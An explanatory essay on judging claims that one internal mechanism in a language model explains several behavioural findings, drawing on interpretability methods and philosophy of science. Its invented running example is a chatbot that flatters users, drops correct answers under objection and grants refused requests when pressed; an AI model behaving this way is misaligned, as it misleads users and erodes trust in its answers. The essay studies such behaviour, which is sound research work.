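# How to test the claim that one mechanism inside an AI model explains many findings

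## What it means to say that one mechanism explains many findings

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model while it works. Researchers also study models' behaviour from the outside, and they usually report it one pattern at a time. One team finds that a chatbot drops a correct answer when the user objects, and another finds that it praises weak essays. Each reported pattern is a finding. A unifying claim is the claim that one mechanism inside the model explains several findings that people first reported separately.

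If a single mechanism produced six unwanted behaviours, developers could monitor that mechanism instead of each behaviour, and perhaps correct all six at once. One recent claim of this kind is that language models have a global workspace, a shared internal space that many separate abilities use. But anyone who already knows the results can usually think of an explanation that fits them, so a good fit may reflect a real discovery or mean very little. To tell which, readers need some background on what researchers can see and change inside a model.

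### What is inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next word or part of a word in a text, then train it further to turn it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. They choose how the network learns but not what it learns, and they mostly don't know what it has learned. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

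The calculation runs through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment in the text. Each list often contains several thousand numbers. Each layer adds its own contribution to the list, so the list at a late layer equals the starting list plus everything added so far. This helps researchers because they can separate the sum into what each component contributed.

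A direction is a pattern across the whole list (raise this entry a little, lower that one, leave most alone) that researchers associate with one concept or trait. If $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the direction, the amount of $v$ present in $h$ is roughly

$$v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2 + \dots + v_dh_d,$$

where $d$ is the length of the list. The usual reason for working with directions, and not with single entries or "neurons", is that many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. One popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model packs in more concepts than it has entries by giving them overlapping patterns. Barez and colleagues are careful to call this a hypothesis, and they treat the idea that concepts correspond to straight directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

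Features are the units of meaning that an interpretability method extracts from a model's activations. The best-known method, the sparse autoencoder, is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Even a very large dictionary can leave a lot out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 16 million entries for OpenAI's GPT-4. When researchers replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

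The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for a pattern inside the model and for the thing the pattern stands for, such as a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge. Two laboratories that each report a "flattery feature" may therefore have found quite different patterns that both stand for flattery.

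A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out one computation. In one well-studied circuit, two attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) work together to let the model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. Circuits come closer to this than directions do, because a direction on its own is at most one part of a mechanism. A full account must also identify which components write the direction into the activations and which ones respond to it.

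### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a simple classifier trained on them. To study refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request, researchers collect many prompts, note whether the model refused each one, and record the activations at one layer. They then train the probe to predict refusal from those activations alone. If it predicts well on new prompts, the layer contains information about refusal.

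*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this same example to argue that a successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. The layer's activations and the refusal could be correlated without either causing the other, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both.

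A more direct test is to change an internal part of the model and see how its behaviour changes. In these interventions, researchers can delete a component's contribution (ablation) or replace it with its value on a different prompt (patching). Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Copying activations from the Italian prompt into the French one, component by component, shows which components shift the answer from Paris to Rome. It doesn't show how the model handles what the prompts have in common, including the fact that the answer should be a city.

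Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction $v$ to its activations $h$, which become $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction could steer a model towards or away from refusing. This is one of the cleanest results in the field, but Barez and colleagues warn that the direction may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal, and that other causally important structures may remain undiscovered.

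### Where the phrase "just-so story" comes from

Several tales in Rudyard Kipling's children's book *Just So Stories* (1902) explain how an animal got one of its traits. In one, the elephant has a trunk because a crocodile pulled on a young elephant's nose. The tale was bound to account for the trunk, because Kipling started from the trunk and worked backwards.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould turned the title into a scientific complaint in a 1978 *New Scientist* article. One of his examples concerned mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash had reported that males were more aggressive towards rival males near the nest before the eggs appeared than afterwards. Barash attributed this to natural selection, reasoning that aggression has drawbacks and benefits a male only while he can still lose the chance to be the father. Gould granted that the story was plausible and might well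 be true, but objected that its support came almost entirely from its fit with natural selection, with little data and no real test.

A year later Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, extended the complaint to a whole style of evolutionary biology, which they called the adaptationist programme. Its practitioners divided an organism into traits and proposed a story about the advantage each trait brought. When one story failed, they replaced it with another of the same type, and hardly any of them concluded that the trait might need a different type of explanation. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left where round arches meet beneath a dome. Any builder who puts a dome on arches gets these spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's in Venice fill them so well that a visitor could think the spaces were made to hold the mosaics.

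Defenders of adaptationism reply that biologists can test an adaptive hypothesis against its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes one procedure, developed by Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, that compares how accurately two models predict the trait. One model includes only natural selection, while the other also allows for influences such as random drift.

A just-so story is an explanation that someone made to fit known facts and never exposed to a test it could fail. It may still be true. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar complaint about their own field, interpretability research. They write that treating hypotheses as conclusions has been common, and that faithful explanations are often hard to distinguish from merely plausible ones.

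### Four claims that travel together

Orzack and Sober also saw that "natural selection explains this trait" can mean that selection played some role, that it was an important cause, or that it is sufficient by itself to explain the trait. Claims about AI models need to be sorted in the same way. Unifying claims are more complicated, though, because they are about one mechanism that explains several behaviours, whereas Orzack and Sober considered one trait at a time.

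An invented case makes this easier to see. Suppose that researchers have published six findings about a chatbot that defers to its users:

- It agrees with opinions the user has just stated.
- It abandons correct answers when the user objects.
- It praises weak work if the user wrote it.
- It lets the user's factual mistakes stand.
- It shifts its political views towards those it guesses the user holds.
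- It grants requests it first refused, once the user insists.

A team now extracts 200 candidate directions from the model's activations. One of them is more active than usual in all six situations. The team names it the deference direction and announces that it explains all six findings. (With 200 candidates to choose from, some match might turn up by luck.) That announcement contains four claims:

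1. The direction exists, as a real structure in the model and not as a by-product of the extraction method or of the prompts the team happened to use.
2. It takes part in each of the six behaviours, so that changing it would change every one of them.
3. It is the same mechanism in all six cases, doing the same job each time.
4. It accounts for most of each behaviour, with only a little left over for other causes.

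Suppose first that the direction is real, and that a probe built on it separates deferring replies from other replies very accurately in all six situations. The direction might still play no part in the deferring. It might encode that the user sounds annoyed, while some other mechanism makes the chatbot defer to annoyed users. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from both brains and AI models to show that a network can contain information it doesn't use. To show that the direction contributes to deferring, the team has to intervene on it and report the six results separately, because an average could be large even if only two of the six behaviours were affected.

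Now suppose the team removes the direction and all six behaviours become rarer. This result alone does not show that one mechanism explains them all. Pulling a fuse can stop both a radio and a toaster, even though they work differently. The direction might represent something general, such as how confident the user seems, which six different circuits use in six different ways. Or it might mix several concepts, which Joshi and colleagues note is possible even when a direction steers behaviour reliably. The agreeing could then depend on one concept and the praising on another.

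Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take one mechanism for several. Joshi and colleagues point out that a concept may occupy several dimensions of the activation space, so that probes trained on different data each recover a different part of it. A second team that studied political views and flattery separately could find two directions and conclude that the deference explanation was wrong, when both directions were parts of one structure.

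Whether there is one mechanism or several also depends on how finely researchers divide up the network. When they enlarge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a single feature for cats may split into features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and other breeds. A deference feature could split into six in the same way. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no uniquely correct way to divide up a network, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. The history of biology, where mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, supports their view. If they are right, "the same mechanism" has no definite meaning until the team says at which level of description the six cases should match and what would count as a difference at that level.

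Even if all of this is true, the direction could still be a minor influence. Suppose the chatbot abandons a correct answer in 60 out of 100 conversations, and in 54 after the team removes the direction. The mechanism is real, shared and causally involved, but nine-tenths of the behaviour remains without it. Steering can hide this. If the team adds a large amount of the direction and the chatbot gives way in all 100 conversations, they have found an effective way to control the behaviour, but they have not learned how much the direction contributes when nobody adds any. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the team has shown that the direction is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but not that it is necessary.

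Removing a component is an imperfect way to measure its share, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss. The figure of 54 might therefore understate what the direction normally does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers who use patching face a related problem, because they assume, often without saying so, that the components they target cover all the causal pathways to a behaviour. One of its examples is a well-known 2023 study by Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, works out who receives something in a sentence. They patched ten attention heads and did not state that these covered all the pathways.

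Six behaviours could also have six unrelated mechanisms, each accounting for almost all of its own behaviour. A team that fitted a separate direction for each behaviour, and measured only how much of the behaviour it could remove with that direction, would get six high numbers but no evidence that the behaviours share a mechanism.

The wording of a paper can make a weaker claim easy to mistake for a stronger one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared what each claim seemed to assert with what its method could establish. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field, not to unreliable results. That seems fair, since terms like "encodes" and "the circuit" are common in these papers and a writer may not mean anything strong by them. A reader who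 sees "this direction explains six findings" still has to work out which of the four claims the experiments addressed.

If a seventh finding turned up and the direction showed no change, Gould and Lewontin's criticism would start to apply to the deference explanation. The team could try the 199 other candidates, or keep the direction and broaden its description from deference to, say, agreeableness or sensitivity to social pressure. Either change might be an honest correction. But unless the team had said beforehand which results would count against its explanation, nobody could tell whether it was correcting the explanation or just replacing one story with another.

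## Whether covering many findings is evidence for an explanation

The deference explanation covers six findings, but six separate explanations could fit them just as well. Most people would still count the single explanation's breadth in its favour. Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries about whether that is right, mostly with physics and astronomy in mind. Some hold that a unifying explanation helps people understand the world, and others that it is also more likely to be true. A developer who wants to rely on a deference direction needs the deference explanation to be true.

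### The case for unification

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher and historian of science, thought that a hypothesis earns much stronger support when it explains facts of a different kind from those that prompted it. He named this the consilience of inductions, because conclusions from unrelated areas have "jumped together". "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence", he wrote. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), reads him as having a particular sort of agreement in mind. A scientist starts with a formula that contains an unknown number, works the number out from one kind of data, and then gets the same number from quite another kind. (Whewell also cared that nobody had foreseen the agreement. Whether that adds anything is a separate dispute.)

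In 1913, the physicist Jean Perrin argued for atoms by showing that 13 measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, agreed. Each measurement used a different phenomenon and assumed that matter consists of atoms. Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, points out that anyone who believed matter was continuous would have to attribute the agreement to chance.

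Michael Friedman gave the idea its modern form in 1974. He argued that people understand the world better when they have to accept fewer independent facts without explanation. For example, the kinetic theory of gases replaces separate laws about pressure, temperature and diffusion with one account of moving molecules.

Friedman therefore needed a way to count independent facts, which is hard. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, splits Newton's law of gravitation into a law for two astronomical bodies, a law for one astronomical body and one smaller one, and a law for two small bodies. Each has its own evidence: the orbits of the planets, falling apples, and a laboratory experiment by Henry Cavendish. It is therefore unclear whether Newton's law counts as one fact or three, and almost any general law can be split this way. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, show that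 a modified version of Friedman's theory escapes an early objection from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, but they also raise a new objection. Interpretability researchers face the same counting problem when one deference direction splits into six narrower ones.

Kitcher kept the basic idea but counted patterns of argument instead of facts, first in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and then in a longer essay in 1989. An argument pattern is the outline of a derivation, with blanks and instructions for filling them. A pattern in genetics might contain the line "organisms with two copies of A develop P", with the instruction that A must be a gene variant and P a trait. Filling in the sickling variant for A and sickle-cell anaemia for P gives a statement about one disease, and other choices give statements about others. Kitcher held that the best explanations come from the set that yields the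 most conclusions from the fewest patterns.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) hold a similar ideal. In *From Observation to Insight*, they describe explanation as finding the smallest collection of reusable mechanisms that explains the largest collection of observations. They want developers to build AI models around such mechanisms, partly because today's models often lack them. They cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but probing showed that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics, so a network can cover many cases without containing the single law that explains them.

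### Unifying without explaining

The easiest way to derive everything from one pattern is to choose a pattern that accepts any conclusion. In "God wills that X; whatever God wills happens; therefore X", any sentence can replace X. Kitcher excludes such patterns by requiring stringency, under which a pattern counts for more if it places tighter restrictions on what can fill its blanks and how the argument runs. The genetics pattern is more stringent because its blanks accept only gene variants and traits. Interpretability can produce patterns as empty as the God one. "The chatbot is sensitive to social context, so it did X" would work for flattery, bluntness, agreement and disagreement.

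Stringency doesn't rule out every empty explanation. Critics of Kitcher noticed that someone could restrict the God pattern to sentences that scientists already accept, which would make it selective but still empty. Someone could also copy a Darwinian explanation and put "God willed that" in front of each line. The deference explanation would have the same flaw if its team defined deference as whatever the six published findings have in common. That definition would exclude plenty of behaviour, but only because the team wrote it to fit those findings.

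Even a serious unification may explain little. Margaret Morrison argued in *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000) that theories often unify phenomena without explaining them. One of her main cases is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light. Maxwell reached its mature form with a very general mathematical method, which let him unify these phenomena without specifying the physical mechanism that produced them. Similarly, a statistical summary that gives each chatbot one number might describe all six deferential behaviours well, even if nothing inside the chatbot corresponded to that number.

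Some philosophers tie explanation to causes. For Wesley Salmon, explaining something means revealing the mechanisms behind it. For James Woodward, it means giving information that people could use to manipulate it. On a strict causal view, unifying many findings counts in an explanation's favor only if the one thing it cites causes all of them.

Kitcher held that people's causal judgements come from their attempts to unify what they know. In his test case, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height, although anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate either from the other. Kitcher's reason is that science can already explain the dimensions of every object with one pattern, based on how objects originate and develop, so a second pattern that derives dimensions from shadows would add nothing.

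The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a case where this reasoning fails. Newton's laws let astronomers derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, and their present positions from their future ones. Both derivations use the same laws and the same kind of information, so they are equally unified. Most people think the present positions explain the future ones and not the other way round, but counting patterns of derivation doesn't distinguish between the two.

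Salmon came to regard both causal and unifying explanations as legitimate. For example, when an aeroplane accelerates for take-off, a helium balloon in the cabin moves forwards. A causal explanation is that air pressure builds up at the back of the cabin and pushes the balloon towards the front. A unifying explanation applies Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to gravity, so the balloon "rises" towards the front. Schurz (2015), in *Causality and Unification*, argues that causal explanations are better because they do more to unify statistical regularities.

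These compromises seem reasonable in general, but they don't help much with a claim about a mechanism inside a network. That is a claim about causes, so an elegant summary of the six behaviours is not enough to support it.

### When one cause is a better bet than several

The best argument for taking unity as evidence of truth is that a single cause can explain what would otherwise be a coincidence. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard, 2018) gives an example from astronomy. In 1979 astronomers discovered two images of quasars (extremely bright, distant objects) with exactly the same spectrum. The match would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were two quasars, but it would be expected if there were only one and a massive object was bending its light on the way to Earth. Astronomers later found the cluster of galaxies that bent the light.

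Hans Reichenbach turned this kind of reasoning into a principle in 1956. He held that we should look for a common cause when two kinds of event happen together more often than they would by chance and neither causes the other. Suppose two actors often fall ill on the same evenings because they eat at the same restaurant, where the food is sometimes bad. The shared food accounts for the whole correlation, so on evenings when it was bad, knowing that one actor is ill doesn't help predict whether the other is.

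The size of the correlation follows from a short formula. Suppose a common cause is present with probability $p$. Its presence raises the probability of one finding from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and the probability of another from $b_0$ to $b_1$. The two findings then occur together more often than independent findings would, by

$$p(1-p)(a_1-a_0)(b_1-b_0).$$

If the cause is present half the time and raises the probability of one finding from 0.2 to 0.8 and of the other from 0.3 to 0.7, each finding occurs half the time. Independent findings would then occur together in 25 cases out of 100, but these occur together in 31, so the excess is 0.06. If the cause is always present, $p$ is 1 and the excess is zero, however strongly the cause affects the findings.

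Correlations can also arise without any common cause. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the past two centuries. Bread therefore tends to be more expensive in years when the sea is higher, but nobody thinks one cause explains both. Any two quantities that climb steadily for separate reasons will be correlated. Researchers who measure a chatbot's behaviours at intervals during training need to watch for this, because many things change steadily as training goes on.

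Separate causes may be more probable even when a single cause would explain everything. Blanchard adapts a medical example from Marc Lange, in which a patient has both pleuritis (an inflammation around the lungs) and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus can cause both symptoms. Alternatively, the patient might have flu, which caused the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, an unrelated disease that caused the rash. Suppose that the symptoms are equally likely on either account. If each of the three diseases affected one person in 1,000, only one person in a million would have flu and Bloom's syndrome together, and lupus would be a thousand times the better bet. But suppose lupus affected one person in 10,000, flu one in 50 and Bloom's syndrome one in 100. Then one person in 5,000 would have both of the separate diseases, and that diagnosis would be twice as good a bet as lupus. (These figures are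 invented to show the arithmetic.)

A chatbot's tendencies to agree with users and to praise them could plausibly have separate causes. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. If raters like both agreement and praise, training could strengthen each behaviour through a different mechanism. Finding both mechanisms in the same model wouldn't be surprising, because training would have encouraged each one directly.

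### Measuring how much a hypothesis unifies

Myrvold's 2003 paper expresses the argument from coincidence as a measure of unification. It uses a Bayesian framework, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence arrives. On Myrvold's account, a hypothesis unifies two findings if assuming it is true makes each finding more informative about the other.

Mars illustrates Myrvold's point. The planet takes 1.88 years to travel round the sky, and about every 2.14 years it seems to stop and move backwards for a while. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy used separate circles for the two motions, so the first number can't be used to work out the second without an extra assumption. In Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, Mars seems to reverse when the Earth overtakes it. Since the Earth takes one year to orbit the Sun and Mars takes 1.88, this happens every 1.88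 ÷ 0.88 = 2.14 years. Myrvold argues that this link counts as evidence for Copernicus. His argument doesn't require assuming in advance that nature is simple, and he thinks nature presents "a bewildering mixture of parsimony and profligacy".

The information that two findings $e_1$ and $e_2$ carry about each other is

$$I(e_1,e_2)=\log_2\frac{P(e_1 \text{ and } e_2)}{P(e_1)\,P(e_2)},$$

which is zero when they are independent. The degree to which a hypothesis $h$ unifies them is the information they carry about each other given $h$, minus the information they carry without it:

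$$U = I(e_1,e_2 \mid h) - I(e_1,e_2).$$

Myrvold then shows that the total support for $h$ is the support from $e_1$ alone, plus the support from $e_2$ alone, plus $U$. The units are bits, and each bit doubles the probability of $h$.

Suppose a newly trained chatbot has a 0.2 chance of abandoning correct answers when a user objects, and a 0.2 chance of praising weak essays. Before anyone proposes a mechanism, the two behaviours seem independent, so the chance of both is 0.04. Researchers test the chatbot and find both. Under hypothesis A, the chance of each behaviour is still 0.2, but the chance of both is 0.16. Under hypothesis B, the chance of each rises to 0.4 and they remain independent, so the chance of both is also 0.16.

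| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each behaviour | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of both | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Support from abandoned answers alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Support from praised essays alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Support from unification | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Total support | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Both hypotheses make the pair of findings four times as probable as before, so observing the pair makes each hypothesis four times as probable, for example raising it from 5% to 20%. Under A, however, a chatbot that abandons correct answers has an 80% chance of also praising weak essays, while under B the chance is 40% whether or not the chatbot abandons correct answers.

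The subtraction in $U$ also stops people from counting one finding twice. If the two behaviours were already known to go together, with a joint probability of 0.16, before anyone thought of hypothesis A, then A would gain no support from the pair. In the deference list, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects and granting a refused request when the user insists look like two ways of giving in to pressure, so an explanation that covers both may deserve less credit than one that covers two unrelated findings.

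Malcolm Forster and Sober made another statistical argument for simpler theories in 1994. A theory with fewer adjustable numbers is less likely to fit the random errors in its data, so it often predicts new data better. As Myrvold notes, this advantage shrinks as the data become more plentiful and precise, unlike the support that comes from unification in his sense.

### Lange's objection

Lange objected in 2004 that Myrvold's measure of unification can be zero for a hypothesis that describes a single cause. For example, given that a patient has lupus, the rash and the pleuritis are independent, so the lupus diagnosis scores zero. Yet the diagnosis unifies the two symptoms in the most obvious sense, because it attributes them to one disease.

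A high score can be misleading too. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light comes in separate packets, or quanta. Lange compares this with the rival hypothesis that light has no quanta but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did. The two hypotheses make the observations equally informative about one another, but Lange thinks the observations support Einstein's more because it gives them a common explanation.

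Myrvold responds in a later paper by separating two kinds of unification. The first is mutual-information unification, which his measure captures. The second is common-origin unification, which means tracing several facts to one source. A hypothesis can have either without the other, and Myrvold argues that only the first kind adds to the support that evidence gives it.

He illustrates this with two records of ten coin tosses that match exactly. He considers three hypotheses: somebody tossed one fair coin and reported the results twice, there were two fair coins, or there were two fair coins whose results happened to match. Compared with the plain two-coin hypothesis, the matching records raise the probability of the one-coin and coincidence hypotheses by the same factor, 1,024. The coincidence hypothesis is still a poor one, because it started out 1,024 times less probable than the plain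 two-coin hypothesis and is now only equally probable. It differs from the one-coin hypothesis in how probable it was at the start.

Blanchard accepts this account of the evidence but argues that common origins affect the starting probabilities. Before anyone looks at the symptoms, a patient is more likely to have lupus than to have two other diseases that are each as rare. Myrvold is wary of turning this into a general rule. Ptolemy, for example, could see that a sun-centred system would tie the planets' motions together, but he reasonably doubted that system because he thought he had strong evidence that the Earth didn't rotate. Roche and Sober go further and argue that, in general, once you know what was observed, learning that a hypothesis would explain it if true gives you no further reason to believe the hypothesis.

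Myrvold seems to be right about the evidence. Blanchard's point about starting probabilities is also sound, but it doesn't help much with AI models. Doctors can look up how common lupus is, whereas nobody has comparable figures for how often a language model handles six similar behaviours with one mechanism. Until better evidence comes in, preferring the single mechanism is mostly a matter of taste.

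### What one mechanism should predict

The deference explanation could easily have the same problem as the lupus diagnosis. If the mechanism is equally strong in every chatbot that researchers have tested, then $p$ is 1 in Reichenbach's formula and the six behaviours won't be correlated across chatbots. The findings could then all be accurate and still provide no support from unification. For that support, researchers need cases in which the mechanism is stronger or weaker, and a prediction about how the behaviours will vary together.

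Hypotheses A and B show which cases to look for. Suppose researchers test another chatbot, trained independently, and the same probabilities apply.

- If it both abandons correct answers and praises weak essays, they learn nothing about which hypothesis is better, since both gave this a probability of 0.16.
- If it does neither, A gains ground, because A made this about twice as probable as B did (0.76 against 0.36).
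- If it does exactly one of the two, B gains a great deal, because B made this six times as probable as A did (0.48 against 0.08).

So finding another chatbot with both behaviours doesn't help us tell the hypotheses apart, even though that is the result most likely to be added to a list of supporting findings. Chatbots that lack one or both behaviours can help, but people rarely write papers about them. Testing these chatbots doesn't require access to a model's internals. Williams and colleagues make the related argument that careful studies of behaviour, including where it breaks down, can narrow the range of possible mechanisms.

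Two behaviours may rise and fall together across existing chatbots because of a cause outside the network. A company whose raters enjoy flattery may also have raters who dislike being contradicted. Its chatbots would then praise users more and abandon more answers than a rival's, even if unrelated mechanisms produced the two behaviours. Researchers can reduce this problem by training the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random numbers at the start. If praise and abandoned answers still rise and fall together across those runs, differences between raters can't be the reason.

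Within a single model, researchers can vary the prompts, for example by describing the user as an expert, a beginner, a friend or an angry customer, and record how active the deference direction is each time. Descriptions that make it more active should make all six behaviours more common. Among prompts on which the direction is equally active, most of the correlation between the behaviours should disappear, as it did for the two actors on evenings with bad food. If a strong correlation remains, something else connects the behaviours.

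A direction that only tracks the user's annoyance could still pass this test, so researchers also need to change the activation along that direction while keeping the prompt the same. This gives them the variation they need when every available model has the mechanism at full strength.

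## Whether fitting known results counts for as much as predicting new ones

The deference team knew all six findings before it chose its direction, so the agreement between the direction and the findings is a post hoc fit. Philosophers call this accommodation and contrast it with novel prediction, where an explanation implies a result that nobody used to develop it and that could have turned out differently. Whewell thought successful predictions carried special weight. John Stuart Mill answered that they were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientists cared about them.

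Scientists still disagree about whether predicting new phenomena supports a theory more than fitting known ones. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, put the question to 492 scientists. Among natural scientists, 54.7% said that new phenomena the theory correctly predicts are better evidence. Among social scientists, 36.4% said so and 42.5% said that known and predicted phenomena count the same.

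### Why successful predictions impress people

In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published a table of the 62 known elements and described three more that he thought would fill gaps in it. Other chemists were sceptical until two of the three were discovered, with the properties he had described. The Royal Society gave him a medal before the third was found. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, points out that the evidence for the third prediction had grown only from 62 elements to 64. Such a small increase can't explain such a large change of attitude, so Maher concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted the last two.

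Maher uses a thought experiment to explain why they were right. One person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, lists the results, and guesses that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance, gets the first 99 right, and also has heads for the last. Their lists are identical, and the first 99 entries on each match the tosses. Yet most people would give the first person's guess even odds and feel almost certain about the second person's. Someone guessing at random would get 99 tosses right about once in $2^{99}$ attempts, so the second person probably has a method that works. On Maher's account, a successful prediction is evidence that the method behind a theory is reliable, which makes the theory's other claims more credible.

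Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. Now the two people seem about equally believable, although one still predicted the results and the other still read them back. Lange argues that we can't learn anything about the next entry from a patternless list unless something ties the entries together. A correct prediction is a sign that something does, but anyone can see the tie in an alternating list. Six findings collected from different papers look more like the patternless list, because the deference team still has to show that something ties them together.

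Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, was more interested in what supporters do when evidence contradicts their theory. He divided a research programme into a hard core of claims that supporters protect and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust. He counted an adjustment as progress only if the adjusted theory predicted something new. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune. A much weaker adjustment came from early chemists who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. To explain why some things gain weight when they burn, they proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

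Suppose a seventh finding didn't fit, and the deference team relabelled its direction "sensitivity to social pressure". Lakatos would ask what the new label implies that the old one didn't. It might imply that the direction becomes active when a user mentions what most people think without taking a side, which the team could check.

Evidence can support a claim even when the claim was derived from it. If a teacher calculates a class's average from its test scores, the scores are bound to agree with the average, and they are the best possible evidence for it. So Lakatos went too far when he also wrote that the only relevant evidence for a theory is evidence the theory anticipated.

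### Mayo's requirement

The test-score example comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who thinks novelty is a stand-in for what she calls severity. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014), she describes severity as two conditions for good evidence: the data must fit the claim, and such a good fit must be very improbable if the claim is false.

Mayo came to this view partly through a dent in her 1976 Camaro. Somebody searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and found one. The police had its driver back into the Camaro, and the fin fitted the dent perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The hypothesis that this driver was responsible came from the data, but a car that hadn't hit hers would hardly have matched so well.

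Her contrasting example is Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that near misses with a giant comet had caused catastrophes in ancient times. When a culture kept records but mentioned no catastrophe, he said it had collective amnesia. He could say this about any culture whose records lacked a catastrophe, whether or not its people had forgotten one, so the explanation could never expose a mistake.

To apply Mayo's test, a reader has to examine both a claim and the procedure that produced it. In 1959 the statistician Leslie Kish described a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. But if researchers check 20 unrelated factors, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, at least one will look significant 64% of the time. The correlation they report may fit the data very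 well and still have passed only a weak test.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo applies severity differently to average test scores and to searches like this one. Mayo (2008) answered that both uses reflect a single idea. In the later paper she also concedes that, in practice, statisticians often have no general way to calculate how much a search has weakened a test. For a claim about an AI model, outsiders may not even know there was a search.

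### Whether the timing matters

On a purely logical view, support depends only on how a theory relates to the data, not on when somebody noticed the relation. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that predictions look impressive because people who propose a theory in advance usually have other grounds for it, and that a mere guess gets no extra support from coming first. Maher accepts that the theory and the data determine how far those data support it, but replies that readers have further evidence, namely whether the theorist knew the data beforehand.

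The logical view has an awkward consequence in the Bayesian framework, which Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980. If a theory $h$ implies a result $e$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(h \mid e)=\frac{P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

When everybody already knows the evidence $e$, $P(e)$ is 1 and the probability of the hypothesis $h$ doesn't change, so old evidence would never support a new theory. Yet physicists counted Einstein's explanation of a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit as strong support for general relativity. Colin Howson proposes using the probability that $e$ would have had if nobody had known it. Myrvold's measure of unification needs similar hypothetical probabilities when the findings are old. These are hard to estimate for chatbots, because researchers who have read about flattery for years can't easily say how surprising it would otherwise have been.

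In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) agrees that it doesn't matter when a result was discovered, but thinks it matters whether someone used the result to build the theory. His example of the problem is a creationist who explains fossils by saying that God put bone-shaped objects in the rocks when making the world. This version of creationism fits the fossil record perfectly because its author used the record to build it.

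Using data to build a theory is often legitimate, though. A nineteenth-century physicist who accepted that light is a wave could shine sodium light through two narrow slits and measure the bright and dark fringes on a screen. The wavelength is

$$\lambda=\frac{dX}{\sqrt{X^2+D^2}},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the slits, $D$ the distance to the screen, and $X$ the distance from the central fringe to the next. The measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave. It gives no support to the idea that light is a wave, since other spacings would simply have given other wavelengths. But once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, a correct prediction about a different experiment supports both.

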